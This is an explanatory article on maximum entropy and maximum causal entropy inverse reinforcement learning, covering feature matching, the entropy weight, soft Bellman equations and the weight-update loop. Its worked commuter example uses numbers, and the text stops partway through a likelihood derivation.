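# Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning and the choice of the entropy weight

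## Inverse reinforcement learning and the terms it uses

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for inferring a reward function from a record of a demonstrator's behaviour. The demonstrator can be a person, an animal or another program. A reward function is a rule that scores each situation, and the inferred one represents what the demonstrator is trying to achieve. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour with a high total score.

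Inverse reinforcement learning is useful mainly because people can often do a task without being able to write down its reward. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of highway driving. A driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but neither was confident that he could put numbers on these trade-offs.

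One could skip the reward and train a program to copy the driver's actions directly. That is simple, but the record covers only the situations the driver met, and traffic is different on every trip. *Learning From Observing Behavior* (Parr, 2024), a set of lecture slides, lists the resulting lack of robustness as the main drawback. A reward function still applies on a road the driver never took, or in a different car.

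### A walk to the station

The standard setting is the Markov decision process, a model of sequential decisions whose outcomes can depend on chance. For example, a commuter walking from home to a railway station each morning can go through the park, along High Street or down Mill Lane.

The **states** are the places she can be: home, park, High Street, Mill Lane, station. The **actions** are what she can do in each. At home she has three, one for each route. On any route, her only action is to walk on to the station, where the walk ends.

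**Transition probabilities** are the chances of each next state, given the current state and action. Heading for High Street or Mill Lane always gets her there. Heading for the park gets her there on 80% of mornings, and on the other 20% the gate is locked and she ends up on High Street. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on where she is and what she does now, not on how she got there.

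The **reward** is a number for each state. Suppose it is 2 for the park, −1 for each street, and 0 for home and the station. The **discount factor** γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t. With γ = 0.9, reaching the park one step from now counts as 1.8. The **return** is the sum of the discounted rewards over a walk.

A **policy** is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. Suppose the commuter heads for the park on half of mornings and for High Street on the other half. A **trajectory** is one run of states and actions. Its probability is the chance of the starting state multiplied by the policy's probability for each action and the transition probability for each move (Gleave and Toyer, 2022, *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). The walk through the park has probability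 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. A walk along High Street has probability 0.6, with 0.5 from mornings when she chose it and 0.1 from mornings when she headed for the park and found the gate locked.

The **occupancy measure** is the discounted frequency with which a policy visits each state and takes each action there. For this commuter, walking on through the park has occupancy 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, walking on along High Street has 0.54, and Mill Lane has zero. The expected return is the sum of each occupancy times its reward, which is 0.72 − 0.54 = 0.18. Heading for the park every morning would give 1.26, the highest return any policy can achieve, so that policy is optimal for these rewards.

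### Running the problem backwards

In inverse reinforcement learning, the rewards are unknown but everything else is given, including a record of her walks. The task is to find rewards for the park and the streets that would explain what she does.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, took the strict version of this question and looked for every reward function under which the observed policy is optimal. For a finite set of states they proved an exact test, which The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) reproduces:

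(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0, for every other action a

R is the list of rewards, one for each state. P₁ is the table of transition probabilities under the demonstrator's actions, Pₐ is the table for some alternative action, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R lists the value of each state, which is the expected return from that state onwards if the demonstrator keeps acting as observed. The test requires that, in every state, the expected value of the next state is at least as high under the demonstrator's action as under the alternative.

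The reward R = 0 passes the test for any observed policy, because every policy then has a return of zero and is therefore optimal. Ng and Russell called this kind of problem "degeneracy", and the zero reward is only its most extreme case. For example, if a commuter heads for the park every morning, that behaviour is consistent with scores of 2 for the park and −1 for each of the two streets, but also with 5 and 4.9, or 0.001 and 0.

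Requiring the observed policy to be the only optimal one rules out the zero reward but still allows rewards arbitrarily close to zero, as Vaidyanath explains in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a review of the paper. Ng and Russell chose among candidate rewards using what they acknowledged were heuristics. They preferred rewards that maximised the gap in value between the demonstrator's action and the next best one, capped the size of the rewards, and added a penalty that pushed most states' rewards to zero. These heuristics produce a single answer, but the recorded behaviour gives no reason to prefer it to the other rewards that fit.

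More data of the same kind would not help either. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, credit Russell with observing in 1998 that even perfect information about optimal behaviour leaves the reward undetermined. Not all of this ambiguity matters, since doubling every reward, for example, changes no optimal policy. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli describe a recent response in *Offline Inverse RL*. It estimates the whole set of rewards that fit and puts off choosing among them.

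The strict version has another weakness, which the half-and-half commuter shows. With both streets scoring the same, her mixture of park and High Street is optimal only if the park has that score too. Any preference, however slight, would make one of her choices a mistake. So the only rewards that pass are the ones under which she does not care where she walks, a strange conclusion about someone who tries for the park every other day. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, raised a similar complaint about methods that look for a reward with a clear winning margin. Quite often no such reward exists, because real behaviour is imperfect and the model may leave out part of what the demonstrator was responding to.

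### Features and what matching them guarantees

With only five states, each can have its own reward. But Ziebart and colleagues modelled the roads around Pittsburgh with more than 300,000 states, one per road segment, too many to learn a separate reward for each from taxi records. They instead described each segment by its contribution to 22 counts, such as miles of a given road type or the number of hard left turns.

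These measured properties are called **features**, and φ(s) is the list of feature values in state s. Researchers usually assume that the reward is a weighted sum of the features, θ · φ(s), where θ is the list of **reward weights**. The commuter example needs two features. Greenery is 1 in the park and 0 elsewhere, and traffic is 1 on either street and 0 elsewhere. A weight of 2 on greenery and −1 on traffic gives the original rewards.

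The **feature expectations** of a policy π are the average discounted totals of the features along its trajectories:

μ(π) = E[ Σ γ^t φ(s_t) ], with trajectories drawn from π

We can estimate these by averaging over recorded trajectories, without knowing the demonstrator's policy. If ten recorded walks include four through the park and six along High Street, the estimate is 0.36 for greenery and 0.54 for traffic.

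Abbeel and Ng built their method on a short argument about these averages. Write μ_D for the demonstrator's feature expectations. Then:

1. Return of π = E[ Σ γ^t θ · φ(s_t) ] = θ · E[ Σ γ^t φ(s_t) ] = θ · μ(π).
2. If μ(π) = μ_D, then θ · μ(π) = θ · μ_D, whatever θ is.

The first line only moves the fixed weights outside the average. The second is useful because it holds for every θ, including the demonstrator's true weights, which are unknown. A program that matches the demonstrator's feature expectations therefore earns the same return as the demonstrator under those true weights. If the two lists of feature expectations are only within a distance ε of each other, and the weights have length at most 1, the returns differ by at most ε.

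To find such a policy, Abbeel and Ng start with an arbitrary one and look for weights under which the demonstrator beats it by the largest margin. They find the optimal policy for those weights, add it to the collection, and repeat the search, now looking for weights under which the demonstrator beats every collected policy. They stop when the largest margin drops below ε. Some mixture of the collected policies then comes within ε of the demonstrator's feature expectations, and the program can follow that mixture by drawing one policy at random at the start of each run.

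They tested this on a grid of 128 by 128 cells in which 30% of moves failed and sent the agent in a random direction. The features were 64 indicators, one for each block of 16 by 16 cells, and only a few blocks had any reward. Two versions of the algorithm approached the demonstrator's feature expectations at similar speeds. The number of demonstrations sufficient for their guarantee depends on the number of features, the discount factor and the desired accuracy, but not on the number of states, which was 16,384 in this test.

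Abbeel and Ng say that their algorithm need not recover the true reward, only a policy that performs about as well as the expert's under it. Even this guarantee depends on the features capturing everything that matters to the reward. Suppose Mill Lane floods and the commuter avoids it for that reason. A policy that heads for the park half the time and for Mill Lane the other half has feature expectations of 0.36 and 0.54, exactly the same as hers, because neither feature measures flooding. The two policies tie under any reward built from greenery and traffic, but the imitating policy does worse under her real reward because it sometimes takes the flooded route. Abbeel and Ng show that this shortfall grows at most in proportion to the largest part of the reward that the features miss.

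If we ignore flooding, any split of the non-park mornings between High Street and Mill Lane gives the same two feature expectations, so infinitely many policies match them. Ziebart and colleagues pointed out that the earlier work was ambiguous in two ways, since many rewards fit each policy and many policies match each set of feature expectations, and that Abbeel and Ng had offered no way to choose.

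### Entropy, the softmax rule and its temperature

The remedy that Ziebart and colleagues proposed depends on a measure of randomness. The **Shannon entropy** of a set of probabilities p is

H(p) = −Σ p ln p

A fair coin has entropy ln 2, about 0.69. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has entropy of about 0.33, because its result is easier to guess, and a two-headed coin has zero entropy. The commuter's choice at home can be measured in the same way. If she splits her mornings evenly between the park and High Street, the entropy is the same as a fair coin's. If she takes the park half the time and each of the two streets a quarter of the time, the entropy rises to 1.04. It reaches its maximum of 1.10 when all three routes are equally likely.

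Randomness also needs a place in the model of the demonstrator, so that an occasional poor choice does not rule out an otherwise sensible reward. The usual device is the **softmax** rule. Let Q(s,a) be the action value, the expected return from taking action a in state s and carrying on from there. The rule makes the probability of each action proportional to an exponential of its value:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/α) / Σ_b exp(Q(s,b)/α)

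The sum in the denominator runs over the actions b available in s and makes the probabilities add up to one. α is the **temperature**. With the original rewards, heading for the park has an action value of 1.26 and each street has −0.9. Under this rule, the commuter heads for the park on 97% of mornings at α = 0.5, 81% at α = 1 and 44% at α = 5. As α approaches zero, the probability that she takes the best action approaches one, and as α grows, the probability of each route approaches one third. Many authors use the inverse, β = 1/α, and call it the inverse temperature or rationality coefficient. A larger β means a more reliable demonstrator. Others leave the temperature out, which amounts to setting α = 1. Ziebart and colleagues did this when they wrote down the action-by-action rule of some earlier work.

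At a temperature of about 3.1, the rule predicts that the commuter heads for the park on exactly half of mornings. She can now prefer the park and still try for it only every other day, which strict optimality did not allow. The drawback is that every action has a nonzero probability, so the model predicts that she takes Mill Lane a quarter of the time even though she never goes there. Gleave and Toyer consider the nonzero probabilities an advantage when the demonstrators are people, who often fall short of the best action in complex tasks, because the model gives some probability to whatever they did.

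For a single choice, the softmax probabilities are also the ones that maximise average action value plus α times entropy. The method that grew out of Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey's *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010) extends that sum to whole trajectories. The **entropy weight** is the factor α, which multiplies the summed entropy of the actions. Researchers dispute its right value because a record of behaviour shows only the joint effect of how much the demonstrator cares about an outcome and how reliably it acts on that preference.

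## How maximum causal entropy picks one policy among many

The commuter's feature expectations do not determine how she divides her non-park mornings between High Street and Mill Lane. Ziebart and colleagues answer this kind of question with the principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes introduced in 1957. The principle selects the probability distribution with the highest entropy among all those that agree with the known facts. The argument for it is that any other choice adds a preference that the facts do not support.

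For a demonstrator, the known facts are the feature expectations, and the problem becomes:

maximise H(π) = E[ −Σ γ^t ln π(a_t|s_t) ]

subject to μ(π) = μ_D

H(π) is the **causal entropy** of the policy. It sums the randomness of each action given only what the demonstrator knew when choosing it, discounting later actions at the same rate as later rewards. Throughout this section, the transition probabilities are known and α is 1.

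The commuter's only real choice is at home. To match a greenery total of 0.36, she must go to the park on half of her mornings. Entropy is then highest when she splits the other half evenly between the two streets, taking each on a quarter of all mornings.

### Three actions and a required average

Suppose a state has three actions with feature values 0, 1 and 2, and the demonstrator's average feature value is 1.5. If the action with feature value 0 has probability p, the actions with values 1 and 2 must have probabilities 0.5 − 2p and 0.5 + p. Any p from 0 to 0.25 gives valid probabilities, so infinitely many distributions match that average.

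| Probabilities of the actions worth 0, 1 and 2 | Average feature | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.693 |
| 0.25, 0, 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.562 |
| 0.116, 0.268, 0.616 | 1.5 | 0.901 |

The top two rows are the ends of the range. Each gives one action zero probability, though an average of 1.5 doesn't justify ruling that action out. The bottom row has the highest entropy of all the matching distributions.

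To find it, attach a multiplier θ to the required average and maximise

−Σ p_a ln p_a + θ (Σ p_a φ_a − 1.5)

over probabilities that sum to one. Setting the derivatives to zero gives ln p_a = θφ_a + constant, so each probability is proportional to exp(θφ_a). With x = e^θ, the required average reduces to x² − x − 3 = 0. The positive solution is x = 2.30, or θ = 0.834, and each action is 2.30 times as likely as the one whose feature value is one lower.

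This is the softmax rule, with θφ_a as the action value. The rule follows from maximising entropy, not from an assumption about the demonstrator, and the multiplier that enforces the average serves as the reward weight. With several steps, the log-probability of an action is, up to a constant, the expected reward still to come plus the causal entropy of the later actions. The next section derives the soft Bellman equations, which compute this sum.

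### Why only one policy wins

In the three-action example, the matching distributions lie along a line, and entropy curves downwards along that line, so it has one peak. This reasoning fails for longer problems if we apply it directly to policies. Gleave and Toyer warn that the problem is not convex in general, and a short example shows why.

Suppose a driver leaves the motorway on a fraction p of trips and stops at a café on a fraction q of those. The only feature counts café stops, and its required average is 0.25, so p × q must equal 0.25. Two policies that match are p = 1, q = 0.25 and p = 0.25, q = 1. Averaging them gives p = q = 0.625, which doesn't match because it produces a stop on 39% of trips. The matching policies lie on a curve, and a function can have several separate peaks along a curve.

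We can also describe each policy by how often the driver stays on the motorway, leaves without stopping, and stops. The two policies become (0, 0.75, 0.25) and (0.75, 0, 0.25). Their average is (0.375, 0.375, 0.25), which keeps the stopping frequency at the required 0.25. The driver could produce this average by tossing a coin before each trip to choose between the two policies, or by following a single policy with p = 0.625 and q = 0.4.

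Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, set out the general version, which replaces the policy with its occupancy measure ρ(s,a). A table of non-negative numbers is a valid occupancy measure if, for every state s,

Σ_a ρ(s,a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ_{s',a} P(s|s',a) ρ(s',a)

Here p₀(s) is the chance of starting in s. The equation requires the time spent in a state to equal the chance of starting there plus the discounted frequency of arriving there. It is linear in ρ, and so are the feature expectations, which are sums of ρ(s,a) times the features. Dividing ρ(s,a) by its sum over all actions in s gives the policy.

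Ho and Ermon then prove that causal entropy is strictly concave in ρ, meaning that a weighted average of two different occupancy measures has more causal entropy than the same weighted average of their entropies. They apply the log-sum inequality to each state and action, where equality holds only if the two policies agree. Intuitively, averaging adds uncertainty about which of the two policies is in use.

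Only one occupancy measure that matches the features can have the highest causal entropy. Suppose two different ones tied for the highest. Their halfway blend would also be valid and match the features, because all the conditions are linear. It would have more causal entropy than either, so neither could have been the highest. In the motorway example, each of the two original policies has an entropy of 0.56 and their halfway blend has 1.08, which happens to be the maximum.

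Ziebart and colleagues had avoided the curvature differently in 2010, by optimizing over the product of the action probabilities along a whole history. The entropy is also concave and the constraints linear in these products.

### What the answer leaves open

The division that recovers the policy is undefined in a state with zero occupancy, because it becomes zero over zero. Neither the features nor the entropy depends on what the policy does in such a state. With finite reward weights, every action has some probability, so the policy visits every state that the demonstrator could have reached. The problem is therefore mainly limited to states that no policy can reach from the recorded starting points. If the commuter moves to a house across the river, a program can still compute a route for her from the learned weights, but her old walks can't be used to check it. As Gleave and Toyer note,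 rewards that fit the same demonstrations can imply different optimal behaviour in states the demonstrations never covered.

The reward weights can also be undetermined even when the policy is unique. Every walk to the station passes through either the park or a street, so greenery and traffic always add up to 0.9. For the policy to head for the park half the time, the park's action value must exceed each street's by ln 2, or 0.69. That difference is 0.72 times the gap between the two weights, so the gap must be 0.96. Weights of 0.96 on greenery and 0 on traffic produce this policy, but so do 0 and −0.96, or 10.96 and 10, so it is impossible to tell from her walks whether she likes trees or dislikes cars.

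Sometimes no finite weights can match the demonstrator's average. If the demonstrator in the three-action example always takes the action worth 2, the average is 2, and only a policy that always takes that action can match it. The softmax gives that action a probability of 0.665 at θ = 1, 0.993 at θ = 5 and 0.99995 at θ = 10, but the probability never reaches 1, so increasing θ always improves the fit to the record.

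This is why Ziebart and colleagues' theorem on the exponential form of the solution assumes that every action has nonzero probability. They remark that letting the averages differ slightly from their required values removes the difficulty. The weight then depends on the tolerance, with θ = 3.04 for a tolerance of 0.05 and θ = 4.61 for 0.01. The same problem arises in the commuter example if we give Mill Lane its own feature to account for the flooding. She never goes there, so the required average is zero and the weight on that feature tends to minus infinity.

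The theorem also requires that some policy can achieve the recorded averages, and a small sample may break this condition. Suppose the commuter headed for the park on ten mornings and happened to find the gate open every time. Her recorded greenery averages 0.9, but the highest expected value under any policy is 0.72. We can fix this by taking only her actions from the record and computing the averages from the known transition probabilities. This gives 0.72, which a policy can achieve, although the weights again go to infinity.

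### A forecasting game

Ziebart's doctoral thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010), justifies breaking ties between policies in favour of the most random one because this minimises the worst-case log loss in forecasting. A forecaster announces a probability for each action and incurs a loss of −ln of the probability it gave to the action that occurs. An opponent sees the announcement and picks the demonstrator's true behaviour, which can be anything with the required feature expectations.

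If a forecaster announces (0, 0.5, 0.5) in the three-action example, the opponent can make the average loss infinite by picking (0.25, 0, 0.75), because the first action then occurs a quarter of the time and the forecaster gave it zero probability. Announcing one third for each action gives an average loss of ln 3, or 1.099, whatever the opponent does.

For the maximum entropy distribution, ln p_a = θφ_a − ln Z, where Z = 8.61 is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. Forecasting with this distribution therefore gives an average loss of ln Z minus θ times the average feature, or 2.152 − 1.251 = 0.901. The opponent can't change this loss, because it has to keep the average feature at 1.5. No forecaster can guarantee a smaller loss, because the opponent could pick the maximum entropy distribution itself. The best forecast against that is the same distribution, which again gives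 an average loss of 0.901.

Ziebart and colleagues prove the result for sequences of actions, extending earlier work by Grünwald and Dawid. The forecaster must know the transition probabilities and may use only what has already happened. They add that maximising other entropies, such as the entropy of whole trajectories, does not provide this guarantee.

How much the theorem supports the choice depends on the features, because they determine what the opponent may do. If all three actions had the same feature value, the theorem would still be true, but every behaviour would match the demonstrated feature average. The best forecast would then give each action a probability of one third, and the forecaster would have learned nothing from the demonstrations.

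The commuter is a less extreme case. The forecast of a half for the park and a quarter for each street has an average loss of 1.04 against anyone with her feature expectations. A forecaster who repeated her recorded frequencies would have an average loss of 0.69, because she never takes Mill Lane. The guarantee also applies only to forecasts and ensures nothing about reward beyond what feature matching already does.

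The list of actions matters as much as the features. Suppose the map records the two pavements of Mill Lane as separate actions. The features and the walks stay the same, but the most random matching policy now divides the non-park mornings equally among three actions instead of two, so Mill Lane's share of all mornings rises from a quarter to a third. The policy is the least committed one only relative to the list of actions someone has chosen.

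Ho and Ermon argue that feature matching generally fails to reproduce expert behaviour unless the features are designed very carefully. Their experiments partly support this. Feature matching mostly came close to the expert on three classic control tasks, but on a simulated four-legged robot it did consistently worse than choosing actions at random. Those runs had no entropy term, so they show the weakness of the features but do not test the use of entropy to choose among policies that match them.

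At the other extreme, Ho and Ermon consider a separate feature for every combination of state and action. Then only the demonstrator's occupancy measure matches, so entropy isn't needed to choose a policy. This doesn't work in a large environment with a limited record, because the program must avoid everything the demonstrator happened not to do.

In one of the 2010 experiments, Ziebart and colleagues simulated a mechanic who tests and replaces parts of a car that will not start. Their model's features were the cost to the owner, the mechanic's profit and the time taken. It predicted the mechanic's next action better than a model based on past frequencies, even with a tenth of the training data. But the simulated mechanic's reward was a weighted sum of those same features, so the experiment could not test what happens when an important one is missing.

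### Why the entropy has to be causal

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2013), in *The Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy for Estimating Interacting Processes*, describe the task as estimating an unknown process from its interactions with a known one. In inverse reinforcement learning, the unknown process is the demonstrator's choices and the known one is the environment. Only the choices remain to be determined, so the entropy being maximized should include only their randomness.

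The entropy of whole trajectories counts more than that. Gleave and Toyer split it into two parts:

trajectory entropy = causal entropy + transition entropy

Transition entropy is the randomness of what happens after each action. For example, heading for the park adds 0.50 because the gate is locked on a fifth of mornings, but taking either street adds none. Maximising trajectory entropy would therefore reward the commuter for choosing a route with an unreliable gate.

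Another candidate is the entropy of the actions given all the states, including later ones. That measure uses information the demonstrator did not have. When the commuter is at home, her choice between the park and High Street is even, with an entropy of 0.69. Knowing where she ended up reduces the entropy to an average of 0.27, because if she is in the park, she must have headed for it, and if she is on High Street, she probably chose it. Causal entropy conditions each action only on the past, so its value here is 0.69.

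Suppose a demonstrator chooses between a safe action with a return of 0 and a risky one that returns +2 or −4 with equal chance, for an average of −1. Maximum causal entropy applies a softmax to the expected returns, 0 and −1, so the policy takes the risky action with probability e⁻¹/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 27%.

Counting transition entropy as well would add ln 2, or 0.69, to the value of the risky action simply because its outcome is uncertain. Its probability would rise to 42%. The formula that Ziebart and colleagues proposed for random environments in 2008 goes further. It spreads probability over whole trajectories, as though the demonstrator could choose the outcome along with the action. Each trajectory's weight is its transition probability times the exponential of its return:

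- safe: 1 × e⁰ = 1
- risky, winning: 0.5 × e² = 3.69
- risky, losing: 0.5 × e⁻⁴ = 0.01

The risky trajectories have 3.70 of the total weight of 4.70, so the probability of gambling under this version of trajectory entropy is 79%. This version also predicts a win on nearly every gamble, although the real odds are even. Changing the loss from −4 to −100 leaves the probability of gambling at 79%, because the losing trajectory already had almost no weight. Under causal entropy, the same change lowers the probability of gambling to practically zero.

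In 2010, Ziebart and colleagues explained that the older model goes wrong because it in effect treats an outcome as certain after subtracting a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of its probability. In the gamble, it subtracts 0.69 from a guaranteed +2, so the risky action looks worth 1.31 when its true average is −1. Gleave and Toyer give a similar example, simplified from Ziebart's thesis, in which a shortcut either reaches the goal or ends in a reward of −100. With heavy enough discounting, the older model favours the shortcut, even though the safe path always has the higher expected return.

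The fault also damages the inference of rewards. Suppose the return is the only feature, and we want the weight that best explains a demonstrator who gambles 27% of the time. A weight of 1 fits exactly with causal entropy, but no weight fits with the 2008 formula, because the probability of gambling it gives never falls below about 49%.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, give the example of an agent crossing a grid while a wind sometimes pushes it off course. Ordinary maximum entropy discounts the possibility of slipping, so it does not predict that the agent will correct its path after a slip. They conclude that the method suits only deterministic environments, or agents that commit to a fixed plan and ignore what happens along the way.

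### The taxi experiment and the 2010 correction

When each action has only one possible outcome, transition entropy is zero and the two versions agree. This was the case in the experiment that introduced the method, where Ziebart and colleagues treated Pittsburgh's roads as a network in which every turn leads where the driver expects. They collected GPS data from 25 taxi drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles, and divided it into about 13,000 trips. After dropping roughly 30% that were too short, too circular or too noisy, they learned the reward weights from a fifth of the remaining trips and tested them on the other 7,403. They assumed that drivers have the same preferences wherever they are going, so they used one set of weights for every destination.

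Each model predicted the route of a test trip from its start and end. One baseline chose the fastest route. Another, maximum margin planning, learned road costs that made the recorded routes cost clearly less than the alternatives. The closest competitor was a **Boltzmann-rational policy**, a softmax over the ordinary optimal action values, which are calculated as if every later choice will be optimal. Ziebart and colleagues scored both its most probable route and the lowest-cost route under its learned costs.

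| Model | Distance shared with the real route | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Boltzmann-rational, most probable route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Boltzmann-rational, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The maximum entropy model was best on every measure, and Ziebart and colleagues report that the differences were statistically significant at the 1% level. But most of the improvement over the fastest route came from learning the drivers' preferences at all. The Boltzmann-rational model already gained about 5.4 percentage points in shared distance, and maximum entropy added one more. Its advantage was clearer in average log probability, which was 1.06 higher, so it gave a typical real route nearly three times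 the probability that the Boltzmann-rational model did.

Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the advantage with three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first stretch of road. Maximum entropy gives each route a probability of one third. The Boltzmann-rational policy gives each of the two equally good actions at A a probability of one half, so the separate route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. On the way back, the same routes get different percentages because the junctions come in a different order. Such distortions can build up on a trip with many junctions.

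The taxi data could not test the formula for random environments, which the 2008 paper had justified by assuming that chance has a "limited effect on behavior". In 2010, Ziebart and colleagues replaced the formula with causal entropy and compared the two on a simulated chase. Three agents moved around a four-by-four grid, each with its own preferences about sharing a square with the others. Each attempted move succeeded with a fixed probability, drawn at random between 0.2 and 1, so chance had a large effect. For each of six settings, the models learned from five runs of 40 steps and predicted the actions in a sixth run.

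Causal entropy consistently predicted the actions better. The simulated agents followed ordinary optimal policies, and their randomness came from planning a varying number of steps ahead, so the simulation did not favour causal entropy by design. However, the evidence is limited because each setting had only one test run. The models also had to learn all three agents' preferences at once. Maximising the agents' joint causal entropy is no longer a concave problem, so Ziebart and colleagues updated one agent at a time and accepted that the resulting policies might not be the best.

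In a second 2010 experiment, Ziebart and colleagues tested how useful the learned reward is when the demonstrator performs badly. They generated five flights of a simulated helicopter trying to hover, with noise added to the controls. Maximum margin planning produced poor controllers because no cost function makes such erratic flights optimal. The causal entropy model only has to match the flights' average features, which is possible even when the flying is clumsy. A controller that then acted optimally for the learned costs did at least as well as the demonstrations under the true cost function, and often better. The guarantee behind this result depends on the true cost being quadratic in the helicopter's state and controls, so that matching the averages of the quadratic terms also matches the average true cost.

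## Computing the policy and the reward weights

Among the policies that match the demonstrator's feature expectations, exactly one has the highest causal entropy. To find it, the standard algorithm turns the matching constraints into a reward, plans for that reward, and adjusts the reward where the resulting policy's feature expectations differ from the demonstrator's. The derivation below follows Gleave and Toyer and starts with α = 1.

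### From constraints to a reward

Give each feature a multiplier, collect the multipliers in a list θ, and add the constraints to the entropy:

Λ(π, θ) = H(π) + θ · (μ(π) − μ_D)

For a fixed θ, the term θ · μ_D in the Lagrangian Λ is a constant, and θ · μ(π) is the expected return of π when the reward is θ · φ(s). The policy that maximises Λ therefore has the highest sum of expected return and causal entropy, so we can read the multipliers θ as reward weights.

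Let g(θ) be the maximum of Λ over policies for a given θ. A policy that matches the demonstrator makes the bracketed term zero, so its Λ equals its entropy for every θ. Therefore g(θ) is at least the highest entropy of any matching policy. When finite weights can produce a match, the minimum of g equals that entropy. The task is then to maximise Λ over policies for each θ and minimise the result over θ.

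To maximise over policies, set the derivative of Λ with respect to π(a|s) to zero. The probabilities in each state must add up to one, which takes another multiplier, m(s). Let d(s) be the discounted frequency with which the policy visits s, and F(s,a) the expected discounted sum of all later rewards and later −ln π terms. The condition is

d(s) [θ · φ(s) + F(s,a) − ln π(a|s) − 1] + m(s) = 0

The solution takes four steps:

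1. Divide by d(s) and rearrange: ln π(a|s) = θ · φ(s) + F(s,a) − (1 − m(s)/d(s)).
2. Write Q(s,a) for θ · φ(s) + F(s,a), and V(s) for the bracket, which is the same for every action. Then π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)).
3. The probabilities add up to one, so V(s) = ln Σ_a exp Q(s,a).
4. By step 2, Q(s′,a′) − ln π(a′|s′) equals V(s′) for every action a′ in the next state. F(s,a) is therefore γ times the expected value of V(s′).

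Steps 3 and 4 give the **soft Bellman equations**, which relate each state to the next instead of summing over every possible future.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) proves in a short lemma that the softmax policy gives a maximum at each state, which a zero derivative alone does not guarantee. Once the values of the next states are fixed, only the softmax maximises average action value plus entropy, and V(s) is that maximum.

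### Restoring α

With an entropy weight of α, the policy maximises expected return plus α times causal entropy. Dividing that objective by α gives the problem we have just solved, with every reward divided by α. So Q/α and V/α satisfy the equations above, and multiplying through gives the general form:

V(s) = α ln Σ_a exp(Q(s,a)/α)

Q(s,a) = θ · φ(s) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/α)

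This is the **soft-optimal policy**. In a state with n actions, V(s) exceeds the highest action value by between 0 and α ln n. As α approaches zero, this excess vanishes and the equations become the ordinary Bellman equations, which take the maximum over actions.

If every run has a last step, one pass backwards from that step solves the equations. Otherwise, we can start from any guess for Q and apply the equations repeatedly, which is called soft value iteration. Kang proves that each pass multiplies the largest error by γ or less, because the output of a log-sum-exp changes by no more than the largest change in any of its inputs. Reducing the error to a hundredth of its initial size takes at most 44 passes at γ = 0.9 and 459 at γ = 0.99. Without discounting, the values may not exist, as we explain in a later section.

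### The loop

It remains to minimise g over θ. The policy already maximises Λ, so a tiny change in the policy has no first-order effect, and the derivative of g is just the bracket, μ(π) − μ_D. Moving θ the opposite way lowers g:

```
θ ← starting guess
repeat
    solve the soft Bellman equations for the reward θ · φ(s)
    π(a|s) ← exp((Q(s,a) − V(s)) / α)
    d(s)   ← discounted visits to each state under π
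    μ(π)   ← sum over states of d(s) φ(s)
    θ      ← θ + η (μ_D − μ(π))
until μ(π) is close enough to μ_D
```

If an agent following the policy encounters less greenery than the demonstrator does, the weight on greenery goes up. The algorithm computes d(s) by starting with the probability of each starting state and carrying these probabilities forward through the policy and the transition probabilities. The step size η needs tuning, and *A Practitioner's Guide to Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Heim, 2019) suggests choosing it by cross-validation and dividing it by a counter that rises with every update.

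### Two updates by hand

The commuter's feature expectations are 0.36 for greenery and 0.54 for traffic. Set α and η to 1 and start both weights at zero.

With no reward anywhere, the policy takes each of the three actions at home a third of the time. It reaches the park on 0.8/3, or 26.7%, of mornings, and its totals are 0.24 for greenery and 0.66 for traffic. The demonstrator's totals are 0.12 higher for greenery and 0.12 lower for traffic, so the new weights are 0.12 and −0.12.

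For the second update, the park has a value of 0.12 and each street a value of −0.12, since walking on is the only action there. At home,

Q(park) = 0.9 × (0.8 × 0.12 − 0.2 × 0.12) = 0.065

Q(either street) = 0.9 × (−0.12) = −0.108

The softmax of these values gives a 37.3% probability of heading for the park each morning, which raises greenery to 0.268. The remaining difference is 0.092, so the weights move to 0.212 and −0.212.

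| Updates made | Weights on greenery and traffic | Mornings heading for the park | Greenery | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0 | 33.3% | 0.240 | 1.099 |
| 1 | 0.120, −0.120 | 37.3% | 0.268 | 1.073 |
| 2 | 0.212, −0.212 | 40.4% | 0.291 | 1.058 |
| 10 | 0.457, −0.457 | 49.1% | 0.354 | 1.040 |
| Limit | 0.481, −0.481 | 50% | 0.360 | 1.040 |

Her walks determine the difference of 0.96 between the final weights, but their average depends on the starting guess. Starting both weights at 10 would have given 10.48 and 9.52, with the same policy.

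### The same step as maximum likelihood

The log loss falls with each update because the loop also climbs the likelihood of the demonstrations. Gleave and Toyer prove this for any reward that is linear in θ. With α = 1, the log-probability of a demonstrator's actions, discounted like the rewards, is

Σ γ^t ln π(a_t|s_t) = Σ γ^t (Q(s_t,a_t) − V(s_t))

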